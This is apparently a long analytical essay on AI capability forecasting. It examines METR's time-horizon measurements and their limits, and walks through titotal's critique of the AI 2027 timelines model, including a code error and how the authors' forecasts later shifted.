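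Ord gave up the constant failure rate after other researchers fitted more flexible curves. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) quotes his later view that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", then proves that such curves can't establish this. For example, an AI could have a constant failure rate on every task, but with a half-life of four hours on half the tasks and 15 minutes on the rest. It would succeed on 45% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then predict 20% success on two-hour tasks, but the AI would succeed on 36%, because nearly all its successes would come from the easier half. The failure rate would appear to fall as tasks got longer, even though it never changed within a task.

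When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent given the task's length. A 50% horizon therefore reflects which tasks a model can do more than its luck on any one of them, and a model that fails a task will often fail it again.

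Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate were constant, the ordinary 50% horizon would be four times as long as the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding on four runs in a row. One analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found it only about 2.4 times as long. In Zhao's model, that implies the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

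This inference requires the first hour of a ten-hour task to be as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of that assumption on two AI models by asking for twice as many steps and scoring only the steps that the shorter and longer tasks shared. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer task in all four experiments. The tasks were artificial, but the results are a good reason to distrust any 99% horizon calculated from METR's curves.

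Moss, whose analysis Zhao summarises, found that even the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes the average over all tasks of a given length or a typical task of that length.

### Tidy tasks and automatic scoring

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, but most paid work is less orderly. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, changing surroundings and the need to coordinate with others, and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a point for every kind it had. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

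Each point of messiness lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points compared with what a task's length would predict. If that held for tasks as messy as producing a research paper, success rates would be roughly 45 to 95 percentage points lower than on METR tasks of the same length and average messiness, though nobody has tested the relationship that far. The trend over time was similar for messier and tidier tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. This suggests that messiness mainly lowers the time horizon without slowing its growth, at least within the narrow range METR could test.

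METR also compared automatic scoring with human review. In August 2025 it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but reviewers judged that none of it was ready to use. The code lacked adequate tests or documentation, or fell short of the projects' standards. Fixing an attempt that had passed took about 26 minutes on average, so the work still had some value. METR cites this result as one reason an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do an eight-hour job.

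Horizons also vary between fields. METR applied its method to other kinds of work and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure may not work at all, because a horizon means little where long tasks aren't reliably harder for AI than short ones. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to AI success in METR's tests of video understanding and in another group's study of a broad range of paid tasks.

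In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the trend with data from inside AI companies. He estimated models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His estimated 80% horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the most capable model of September 2026, he estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes and Google's about nine. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

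Part of this gap may come from whose working times were used to measure task length. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own experienced staff would take, the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers would account for much of a 33-fold gap. Naam's METR figures were also converted from another index, not measured by METR. The slower growth is harder to explain, since a constant difference between contractors and staff wouldn't cause it. But four months is a short period, and employees may give harder tasks to better models, which would hold down the measured success rate.

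METR's newest tests include some that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The trial with experienced developers

METR's best-known evidence against overinterpreting its own time horizon chart is a randomised trial from the first half of 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

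The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 39%), but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a reason for some suspicion of surveys in which workers estimate their own gains from AI, including several of those behind the productivity forecasts.

The result is compatible with METR's chart, despite seeming to contradict the chart's one-hour horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trial's tasks took about two hours each. If outsiders would have needed 5 to 18 times as long, those tasks correspond to 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, and the fitted curve gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 3–9% chance of completing one unaided. An assistant that nearly always needs correcting could easily slow an expert down. Because the ratio comes from only five problems, this calculation shows that the findings can fit together but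 doesn't prove why AI slowed the developers.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools and more developers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates are consistent with no effect.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to join the trial, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without it. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial understated AI's benefit. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger and began redesigning the experiment. Such trials measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work. The AI 2027 team has since moved from time horizons towards uplift and revenue.

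### Twenty months of new models

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about one hour, so horizons at any later date are easy to predict from a constant doubling time:

horizon in hours = 2^(months since March 2025 ÷ doubling time in months)

A time horizon of one hour grows to about 7 hours in 20 months if it doubles every seven months, and to 32 hours if it doubles every four. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with Rein, who co-wrote the original paper, and the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

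| Date | Model | Measured horizon | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 4 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 3 hours | 6.7 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, new tasks | Up to 27 hours | 7.2 hours | 32 hours |

The original seven-month doubling trend was clearly too slow. Even if the new tasks made horizons look three times longer than they should, the best models would have horizons of nine hours, longer than the trend predicted. METR had also published an extrapolation of the faster 2024–2025 trend, but it based its headline range for month-long tasks, late 2028 to early 2031, on the slower one.

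METR changed its tasks for the November report, adding much longer ones and some with more open-ended goals, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, which would suggest that progress had slowed sharply. But Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If horizons had doubled that fast since March 2025, they would have reached 47 hours by November. The most likely explanation is that the new suite gives some models shorter horizons than the old one did, though a trend line also doesn't have to pass through the best model at either end.

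The change of tasks makes it hard to judge individual forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. She decided within weeks that this was too low, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure is very close to her original median, but she was forecasting results on the old task suite.

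### If growth in compute slows

METR's trend plots time horizons against model release dates, but models improve because developers use more compute and better methods. Between GPT-2 and early 2025, the compute used to train leading models grew at least 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings, while horizons doubled about ten times. If money or chips run short, horizons could grow more slowly over time even though the relationship between compute and horizons stays the same.

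*METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for a related reason. Developers had recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This spending could grow very quickly only while it was a small part of total spending. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November report shows no such slowdown yet.

Crox's scenarios give some idea of how a slowdown in compute growth would affect time horizons. Yearly growth in compute slows from 4 times to 2.5 times in the central scenario and 1.5 times in the conservative one. Suppose horizons are now 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, and that their growth slows in proportion to compute growth.

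| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of horizons | Months until one-month tasks | Months until one-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.6 months | 9 | 22 |
| 2.5 times | 5.4 months | 14 | 34 |
| 1.5 times | 12.3 months | 32 | 76 |

The objection was more serious in 2025, when a one-month time horizon was more than seven doublings away. It is now fewer than three doublings away, and only a severe slowdown would delay it by much more than a year. Forecasts that depend on tasks of a year or longer are still very sensitive to compute. They are also sensitive to AI's help with AI research, which Kwa and colleagues expected to become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours.

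## Checking the equations and code of the AI 2027 timelines model

METR projected its trend forward at a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Project used the same measurements in the timelines model it published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, but it let the doubling time shrink in many runs and added a speedup from AI helping with AI research. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model's equations and its roughly 300 lines of code. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied briefly that month and at length in December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They conceded several mistakes, including an error in the code, but defended the feature titotal objected to most.

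### Two routes to a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) count a company as having a superhuman coder if it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer it has, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

Their simpler method, time horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and calculates how long the horizon will take to reach the level a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic put that level at a month and a half of work and Lifland at ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and its testers were not the best engineers.

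Both assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, and gave weight to three ways the doubling time might change. The table shows what each of the three implies at the middle of their ranges, with a 2,000-hour working year and no speed-up from AI.

| Change in the doubling time | Weight (Lifland, Jurkovic) | Months until 1.5-month tasks | Months until ten-year tasks |
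|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time (superexponential) | 45%, 40% | 29 | 37 |
| No change (exponential) | 45%, 50% | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time (subexponential) | 10%, 10% | 71 | 168 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times longer than Jurkovic's, but in the superexponential case AI meets it only eight months later. The model then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI than the public does.

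Lifland put more trust in the other method, called benchmarks and gaps. It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. The forecasters estimate when AI will score 1.5 on five of the seven problems, a score they think is about the best a human could reach in eight hours. They then add the time needed to close seven gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder.

| Gap to close | Lifland, months | Jurkovic, months | FutureSearch, months |
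|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 43 | 33 | 75 |

FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that contributed its own estimates, agreed with the list of steps. But it argued in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that the distance to superhuman coding could still be very large, since the starting point is an AI that writes about 500 lines of code in a controlled setting. *Comments on AI 2027* raises the more general doubt that forecasters tend to discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The model adds time for unlisted gaps, but Lifland adds less than six months.

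### The speed-up from AI research

Both methods count progress in months at the pace of 2024, then convert those months into calendar time. The forecasters assumed that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and compute for the other half, and that AI speeds up only the work on algorithms. If AI makes algorithmic progress m times as fast, then

overall pace = (1 + m) ÷ 2

In the time horizon extension model, m starts at about 1.1. By the time a superhuman coder exists, m has reached 5.5 in Jurkovic's estimate and 8.5 in Lifland's, so Lifland's overall pace is then 4.75 times that of 2024.

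In the case labelled "exponential", the horizon doubles with every 4.5 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Because AI speeds up research in the model, each doubling takes less calendar time than the last, so the curve isn't exponential in calendar time. Titotal thought the label was misleading. The AI Futures Project replied that the curve is exponential when plotted against progress, but added a note to the write-up that the label leaves out AI's effect on research.

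### A horizon that becomes infinite after 45 months

Lifland and Jurkovic gave no equation for the superexponential case, only the rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Titotal worked out what the rule implies. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes a fraction a less time than the last, then n doublings take

T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … + T(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ = (T ÷ a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

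If the first doubling takes T months and each later doubling takes a fraction a less time than the one before, n doublings take T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) ÷ a months. As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take no longer than T ÷ a months. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a reduction of 10%, this limit is 45 months, which is reached at about the end of 2028.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start | 80% horizon reached |
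|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 30 minutes |
| 2nd | 4.1 months | 8.6 | 1 hour |
| 3rd | 3.6 months | 12.2 | 2 hours |
| 4th | 3.3 months | 15.5 | 4 hours |
| 5th | 3.0 months | 18.4 | 8 hours |
| 10th | 1.7 months | 29.3 | 1.5 months |
| 20th | 18 days | 39.5 | 130 years |
| 30th | 6 days | 43.1 | 134,000 years |

The formula T ÷ a doesn't include the starting horizon. A Reddit user had already rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings. The median moved so far because, at a constant 4.5 months each, these doublings would take more than 13 years without any speed-up from AI. In the superexponential runs, the extra doublings delay Lifland's ten-year horizon by only eight months, so the most likely date stayed the same.

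Titotal accepted that a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, and the model stops using this one at the superhuman coder threshold. But if AI that is sixty billion times worse still reaches that threshold on nearly the same date, the formula needs strong support from evidence or theory, and titotal found neither.

The AI Futures Project replied that the Reddit test lowered the starting horizon without also lengthening the first doubling time. In its view, the two are linked because doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. Under the model's rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to double that horizon and nearly 160 years to reach a 15-minute one.

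This answers the nanosecond test well, but it makes the result very sensitive to the first doubling time. The forecasters' range of 2.5 to 9 months puts the infinite horizon 25 to 90 months away. The 10% reduction in each successive doubling time matters about as much, and the April 2025 model gave it no range. AI would reach ten-year tasks after 51 months with a 5% reduction and after 28 months with 15%. Lifland added a range for this number in May. Titotal also wanted a range for the 15-minute starting horizon, which matters much less because halving it would add one doubling.

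One commenter on the critique pointed out that, because of the weights, making Lifland less certain about the exponential case can make his median earlier. The superexponential runs make up 45% of his total, so if almost all of them finished before almost all the exponential ones, his median would fall among the fastest ninth or so of the exponential runs. Greater uncertainty about the exponential case would then move the median earlier. The two groups overlap a good deal in practice, which weakens the effect, but it is still a reason not to read the median as a typical run of either kind.

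### The backcast and the error behind it

Titotal then ran the model backwards, and m shrank until it fell below 1. Taken literally, this would mean that past AI tools made research slower than having no AI at all. The model put overall progress in 2022 at about 0.6 times the normal pace. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster since 2022, a much smaller change than the model implies.

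Lifland traced the problem to a mistake in the code. Let s be the share of the distance to a superhuman coder that AI has covered. With Lifland's numbers, the published code and the formula he had meant to write were

published: m = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)ˢ

intended: m = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)ˢ

Both formulas for m start at 1.1 and end at 8.5. Halfway between, the published formula gives 3.06 and the intended one gives 1.87. Before the starting date, s is negative, so m falls towards zero in the published formula but never drops below 1 in the intended one. A reader of the critique had suggested much the same fix in June, keeping human-driven progress constant and letting only AI's contribution grow.

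The error made the whole forecast too early. Lifland's exponential case, including the months for cost and speed, requires about 77 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The published formula converts these to roughly 40 calendar months, and the intended formula to 50. The AI Futures Project estimated that the error made its median about nine months too early.

It also distorted the comparison with past models. GPT-3 came out about 57 months before the model's starting point, and METR's data give it an 80% horizon of two seconds. Running Lifland's median settings backwards gives these estimates for it:

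| Case | Published formula | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 13 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Exponential | 0.8 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

After the error is corrected, the superexponential case comes closer to the truth than the exponential case, reversing the original result. The AI Futures Project found the same reversal across all of METR's models and admitted that the better superexponential fit was partly luck, because nobody had run the backcast before publication.

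The corrected fit is also poor evidence for superexponential growth. The exponential case misses GPT-3 because the forecasters chose a doubling time of 4.5 months to reflect recent progress, while the long-run figure was about seven months. With a constant doubling time of seven months, GPT-3's horizon comes out at about three seconds, which is as close as the superexponential curve gets. The authors also give little weight to GPT-3's result because it comes from very short tasks, unlike those METR uses for newer models.

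### A fitted curve that the simulation ignored

The benchmarks-and-gaps write-up fits an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, and the curve reaches 1.5 in 2026. Such a curve needs a ceiling, which Lifland and Jurkovic guessed was about 2. When titotal instead estimated the ceiling from the data, it came out just above the scores AI had already reached, so the curve never reached 1.5. Lifland and Jurkovic rejected that fit because METR's own reference solutions score 1.0, well above its ceiling. They were right to reject it, but the 2026 date then depends mostly on their guess about the ceiling.

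Titotal's more serious finding was that the fitted curve had no effect on the simulation. The code contains no RE-Bench data, and each forecaster typed in a range of dates instead. Lifland's 80% range was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026. The curve gave a range of early 2026 to early 2027.

At first titotal called this a falsehood and wrote that the authors had left the dates out of their write-up. After finding the dates in a table, titotal withdrew the charge and apologised, but still held that readers would assume the curve fed the simulation. The April text, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, supports both sides. The table comes soon after the chart and gives different ranges for different forecasters, which a single fitted curve could not produce. But the text never says plainly that the ranges are judgements, and the authors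 later added a sentence saying so.

The next stage of this method has a similar weakness. The forecasters guessed what the doubling time would be when AI reaches 1.5 on RE-Bench, and their median was three months, partly because growth might have been superexponential until then. The code used that guess even in runs where growth was supposed to be exponential throughout. The forecasters agreed that this was "not implemented in an ideal way" and that the RE-Bench stage had little purpose. They had kept that stage from a version that predated METR's time horizon paper, and they dropped it from the model's successor.

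### A graph from outside the model

*AI 2027* included a graph of time horizons rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. When Titotal asked about the difference, Lifland confirmed that the curve came from a simpler formula, not the model. The formula was meant to give a rough picture of the scenario, and he had run out of time to replace it. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose inclusion would have made the fit look worse.

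Lifland then selected the simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The published curve lay at the edge of these runs and grew much faster in 2025 than most of them. By December the authors had also found that the code mistakenly made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the horizon, so the graph didn't match its caption either.

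The graph mattered because Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had publicly compared new AI models with it. When OpenAI's latest models landed near the curve, Alexander counted this as support for one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo called the result consistent with superexponential growth but said it was far too early to tell. In its defence, the team points out that typical runs of the real model had lower horizons in 2025 than the graph showed, so the new results would have beaten the real forecast and looked like stronger evidence for early dates. The team is right about the speed of progress in 2025, but results that match a curve from a separate formula can't confirm a model that produces a different curve.

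### Six curves through the same points

METR's original data covered only 11 models. Titotal counted nine parameters in the time horizon method and about five more in the benchmarks and gaps method, far too many for so few data points to determine. To demonstrate this, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves. Both matched the past data almost perfectly, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

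Titotal then drew six possible futures, each with a plausible story, but did not present any of them as a forecast. The dates are for the thresholds that Jurkovic and Lifland set.

| Assumption | 1.5-month tasks | Ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's superexponential case, with AI speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues unchanged | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
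| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten-hour tasks | Never | Never |

The top two are already ruled out, because in November 2026 METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% reliability for public models, far short of a month and a half of work (about 250 hours) at 80% reliability. Horizons have so far grown faster than METR's long-run trend. The remaining three are still possible.

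The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique but disagreed about the remedy. Titotal preferred a simple exponential, as METR did, because each added parameter is another place where a forecaster's prior opinion can enter. Lifland replied that he would have to allow for things like AI's help with research anyway, and that readers can inspect a number in a model more easily than an adjustment in his head. Both points are fair, but an inspectable number is only useful if the write-up explains it, and the write-up barely explained the 10%.

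### Peter Johnson's corrections

Peter Johnson had criticised the model before titotal published. Lifland revised both methods on 7 May 2025. He credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change, but noted that Johnson didn't necessarily endorse them. The AI Futures Project later paid Johnson and titotal $500 each under a scheme that rewards people for finding errors.

The revision that changed the forecast most was to how the model handles diminishing returns to research. In the April version, if AI made research on algorithms eight times as fast, progress was also eight times as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. The revised version assumes, as Davidson's takeoff model does, that each doubling of cumulative research produces the same amount of progress. An eightfold speedup then cuts the time for the next doubling to an eighth of what it would have been at the old rate of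 research. If research doesn't speed up further, each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because it requires twice as much new research. By the fourth doubling, progress is back to its old pace.

Johnson's criticism also led Lifland to change when superexponential growth begins. In the April version, a run was superexponential either from the first day or not at all. Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up of the revised version describes a 25% chance that superexponential growth starts immediately and a chance of it starting later that rises as horizons lengthen. Lifland also put ranges on the 10% and on the share of progress that comes from software, and raised the middle estimate of that share from 50% to 55%. He revised his forecasts of growth in compute and research staff as well.

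Titotal found the delayed start bizarre because, if growth is exponential now, the recent acceleration in METR's data can't be a reason to expect superexponential growth later. Lifland answered that the reasons to expect superexponential growth are about long tasks, so they apply more strongly once AI can do such tasks. The delay follows from those reasons, so it improves on the April version even if the reasons are weak.

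### Whether doublings should get easier

Lifland and Jurkovic originally gave four reasons for superexponential growth but later gave up two of them. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after training, and Grok 3 about one month after. Titotal pointed out that this would make progress slower than release dates suggest, because the two models would have been finished about six months further apart than they were released. Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument. They also agreed that the second reason, METR's faster doublings in 2024 and 2025, was weak evidence, because growth might have moved to a new constant rate.

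The other two reasons are about the nature of long tasks, and by December the authors thought these reasons justified a weight above the 45% Lifland had given. They claimed that each doubling of the horizon should take a smaller increase in effective compute than the last, though not necessarily less calendar time.

One of these arguments starts from an AI that is better than people at every coding task. It would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length, so its 80% horizon would be infinite. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of compute, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite point, which is impossible under exponential growth. METR made the same argument in its original paper.

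Titotal found an infinite horizon absurd if taken literally, since it would require tasks that take a person forever. The AI Futures Project replied that METR's scale measures tasks by how long people need, so an infinite horizon means only that there is no length at which the AI starts to fall behind. It also gives the AI as much working time as the person had, and computing power in proportion. The authors consider three possibilities for an AI with better planning skills than people:

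- Its success rate rises with task length, because it has more time to recover from mistakes.
- Its success rate falls but levels off above 80%.
- Its success rate drops below 80%, but only on enormously long tasks.

The horizon is infinite in the first two cases, which they think are much more likely, and finite but huge in the third. As a check, they imagine human programmers sped up a hundredfold. If a programmer has a chance q of completing a task in one attempt and can recognise success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which exceeds 80% whenever q is above about 1.6%.

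I find no fault in the logic, but it concerns the end of the curve rather than the middle, which the forecast depends on.

Growth could stay exponential until AI can do ten-year tasks and only then become much faster. Lifland and Jurkovic made this point themselves in an April 2025 footnote, where they doubted how much the argument proved about the range they were forecasting. In December they still thought such a late change was conceivable, but guessed that growth would speed up gradually and that this would be visible earlier.

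Their other argument is about where the bend should begin. Short tasks mostly need specialised knowledge that differs between tasks, while long tasks mostly need planning, dividing the work, noticing mistakes and trying again. These skills carry over between long projects, so an AI that acquires them should improve at many long tasks at once.

Titotal doubted this for AI in particular. An amateur can often finish a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long one takes years of experience, and language models have far more examples of short tasks to learn from than long ones. Titotal also asked what would cause the later doublings. At the model's median settings, the horizon grows from 1,000 years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Developers can't add much data, computing power or staff in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately.

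The problem with the formula starts well below Lifland's threshold, so it matters even if a superhuman coder arrives before AI can do 1,000-year tasks. On the same settings, AI in the model goes from one-year tasks to ten-year tasks in three and a half months. The transfer of planning skills could produce a jump like that, though no one has observed one.

Lifland tested the formula against his intuition by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, without first calculating what his estimates would imply. His estimates implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He concluded that the formula was too aggressive for short tasks compared with long ones, and that substantial acceleration would probably begin with tasks of weeks to months. He kept the formula for the successor model because he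 found no better one that was as simple, but changed the median reduction to 8%.

The starting point makes a large difference. The table shows the time needed to reach ten-year tasks if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and there is no speed-up from AI research.

| Pattern of doublings | Months until ten-year tasks |
|---|---|
| Constant throughout | 73 |
| 10% faster each time, beginning with one-week tasks | 60 |
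| 30% faster each time, beginning with one-week tasks | 47 |
| 10% faster each time from the start, as in April 2025 | 37 |

So someone who accepts both the argument about planning skills and Lifland's view of when those skills begin to matter should still expect a later date than the April model gave in its superexponential case.

Later measurements also count against an immediate start to superexponential growth. With the code error fixed, Lifland's median settings give an 80% horizon for November 2026 of 30 to 40 hours in the superexponential case and about 7 hours in the exponential one. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so its 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. METR's new tasks may give shorter horizons than the old ones, but even extrapolating from March 2025 at its reported growth rate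 gives a 50% horizon of 47 hours, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of only 8 to 12 hours. A superexponential curve with a slower first doubling could still fit these numbers, and the best public models have not yet reached the tasks of weeks to months where Lifland expects the acceleration to show.

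## Which changes moved the AI 2027 authors' forecasts

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by several years, first later and then earlier again. Faults in the model caused most of the shift to later dates, and faster AI progress caused most of the shift back to earlier ones.

The table separates the model's median, which is what the equations give with a forecaster's inputs, from the overall median, which is what the forecaster believes after allowing for things the model leaves out. In December 2025 the authors replaced the superhuman coder milestone with a somewhat weaker one, the automated coder. This is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working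 without AI.

| Published | Milestone | Forecaster | Model's median | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland | August 2027 (time horizon extension) | 2030 |
| Same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | Lifland | November 2029 | – |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland | About 2032 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Lifland | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
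| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | 2029 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | 2030 | 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Lifland | – | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | – | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Lifland | – | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Halstead | – | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | About December 2027 | November 2027 |
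| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | – | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors | February 2027 (selected runs) | During 2027 |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable. Since August 2026 the forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically possible. Before that, the authors hadn't settled whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown, and some of them didn't allow for one.

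### What outside criticism changed

In their December 2025 reply to titotal, the authors reported that corrections to the time horizon method had moved Lifland's modelled median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Titotal and Peter Johnson prompted most of these corrections, and the authors found a few minor ones themselves. The code error accounts for nine months of the 27-month shift. Much of the rest probably comes from the treatment of diminishing returns to research, which Lifland changed after Johnson's criticism.

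Lifland's own forecast changed much less, because his overall median was already 2030. (The December 2028 date he gives for the model presumably comes from the benchmarks and gaps model.) The corrected time horizon model gave a date within about a year of his median, and he wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he was glad he had allowed for undiscovered mistakes. Anyone who relied on the published equations, however, got a date more than two years too early by the authors' later estimate.

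In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had already reported at the scenario's publication that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, and that other team members expected later dates, some in the early 2030s.

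### The three stages of the December 2025 model

The new model, called the AI Futures Model, follows a leading company's AI through three stages.

The first stage ends when the automated coder arrives. The forecaster picks the time horizon that such an AI would need, and METR's trend gives the effective compute needed to reach it. The date also depends on how fast compute and staff grow, how much AI speeds up research before then, and whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

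The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI writes all the code, compute for experiments is the main bottleneck, so how much a company learns from each experiment matters more.

In the third stage AI does all the research on AI, and progress may or may not keep accelerating. The authors ask what would happen if only research taste improved, with no additional compute. If each doubling of research speed takes *b* times as long as the one before, Titotal's formula for time horizons also applies, with *b* in place of 1 − a.

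The takeoff model published with *AI 2027* had a *b* of about 0.7, so ten doublings would take 3.2 times as long as the first. In the new model's median case *b* is 1.2, and ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first. The forecasters calculate *b* from three estimates, none of them well measured: how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than median ones do, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In 38% of simulations *b* is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7.

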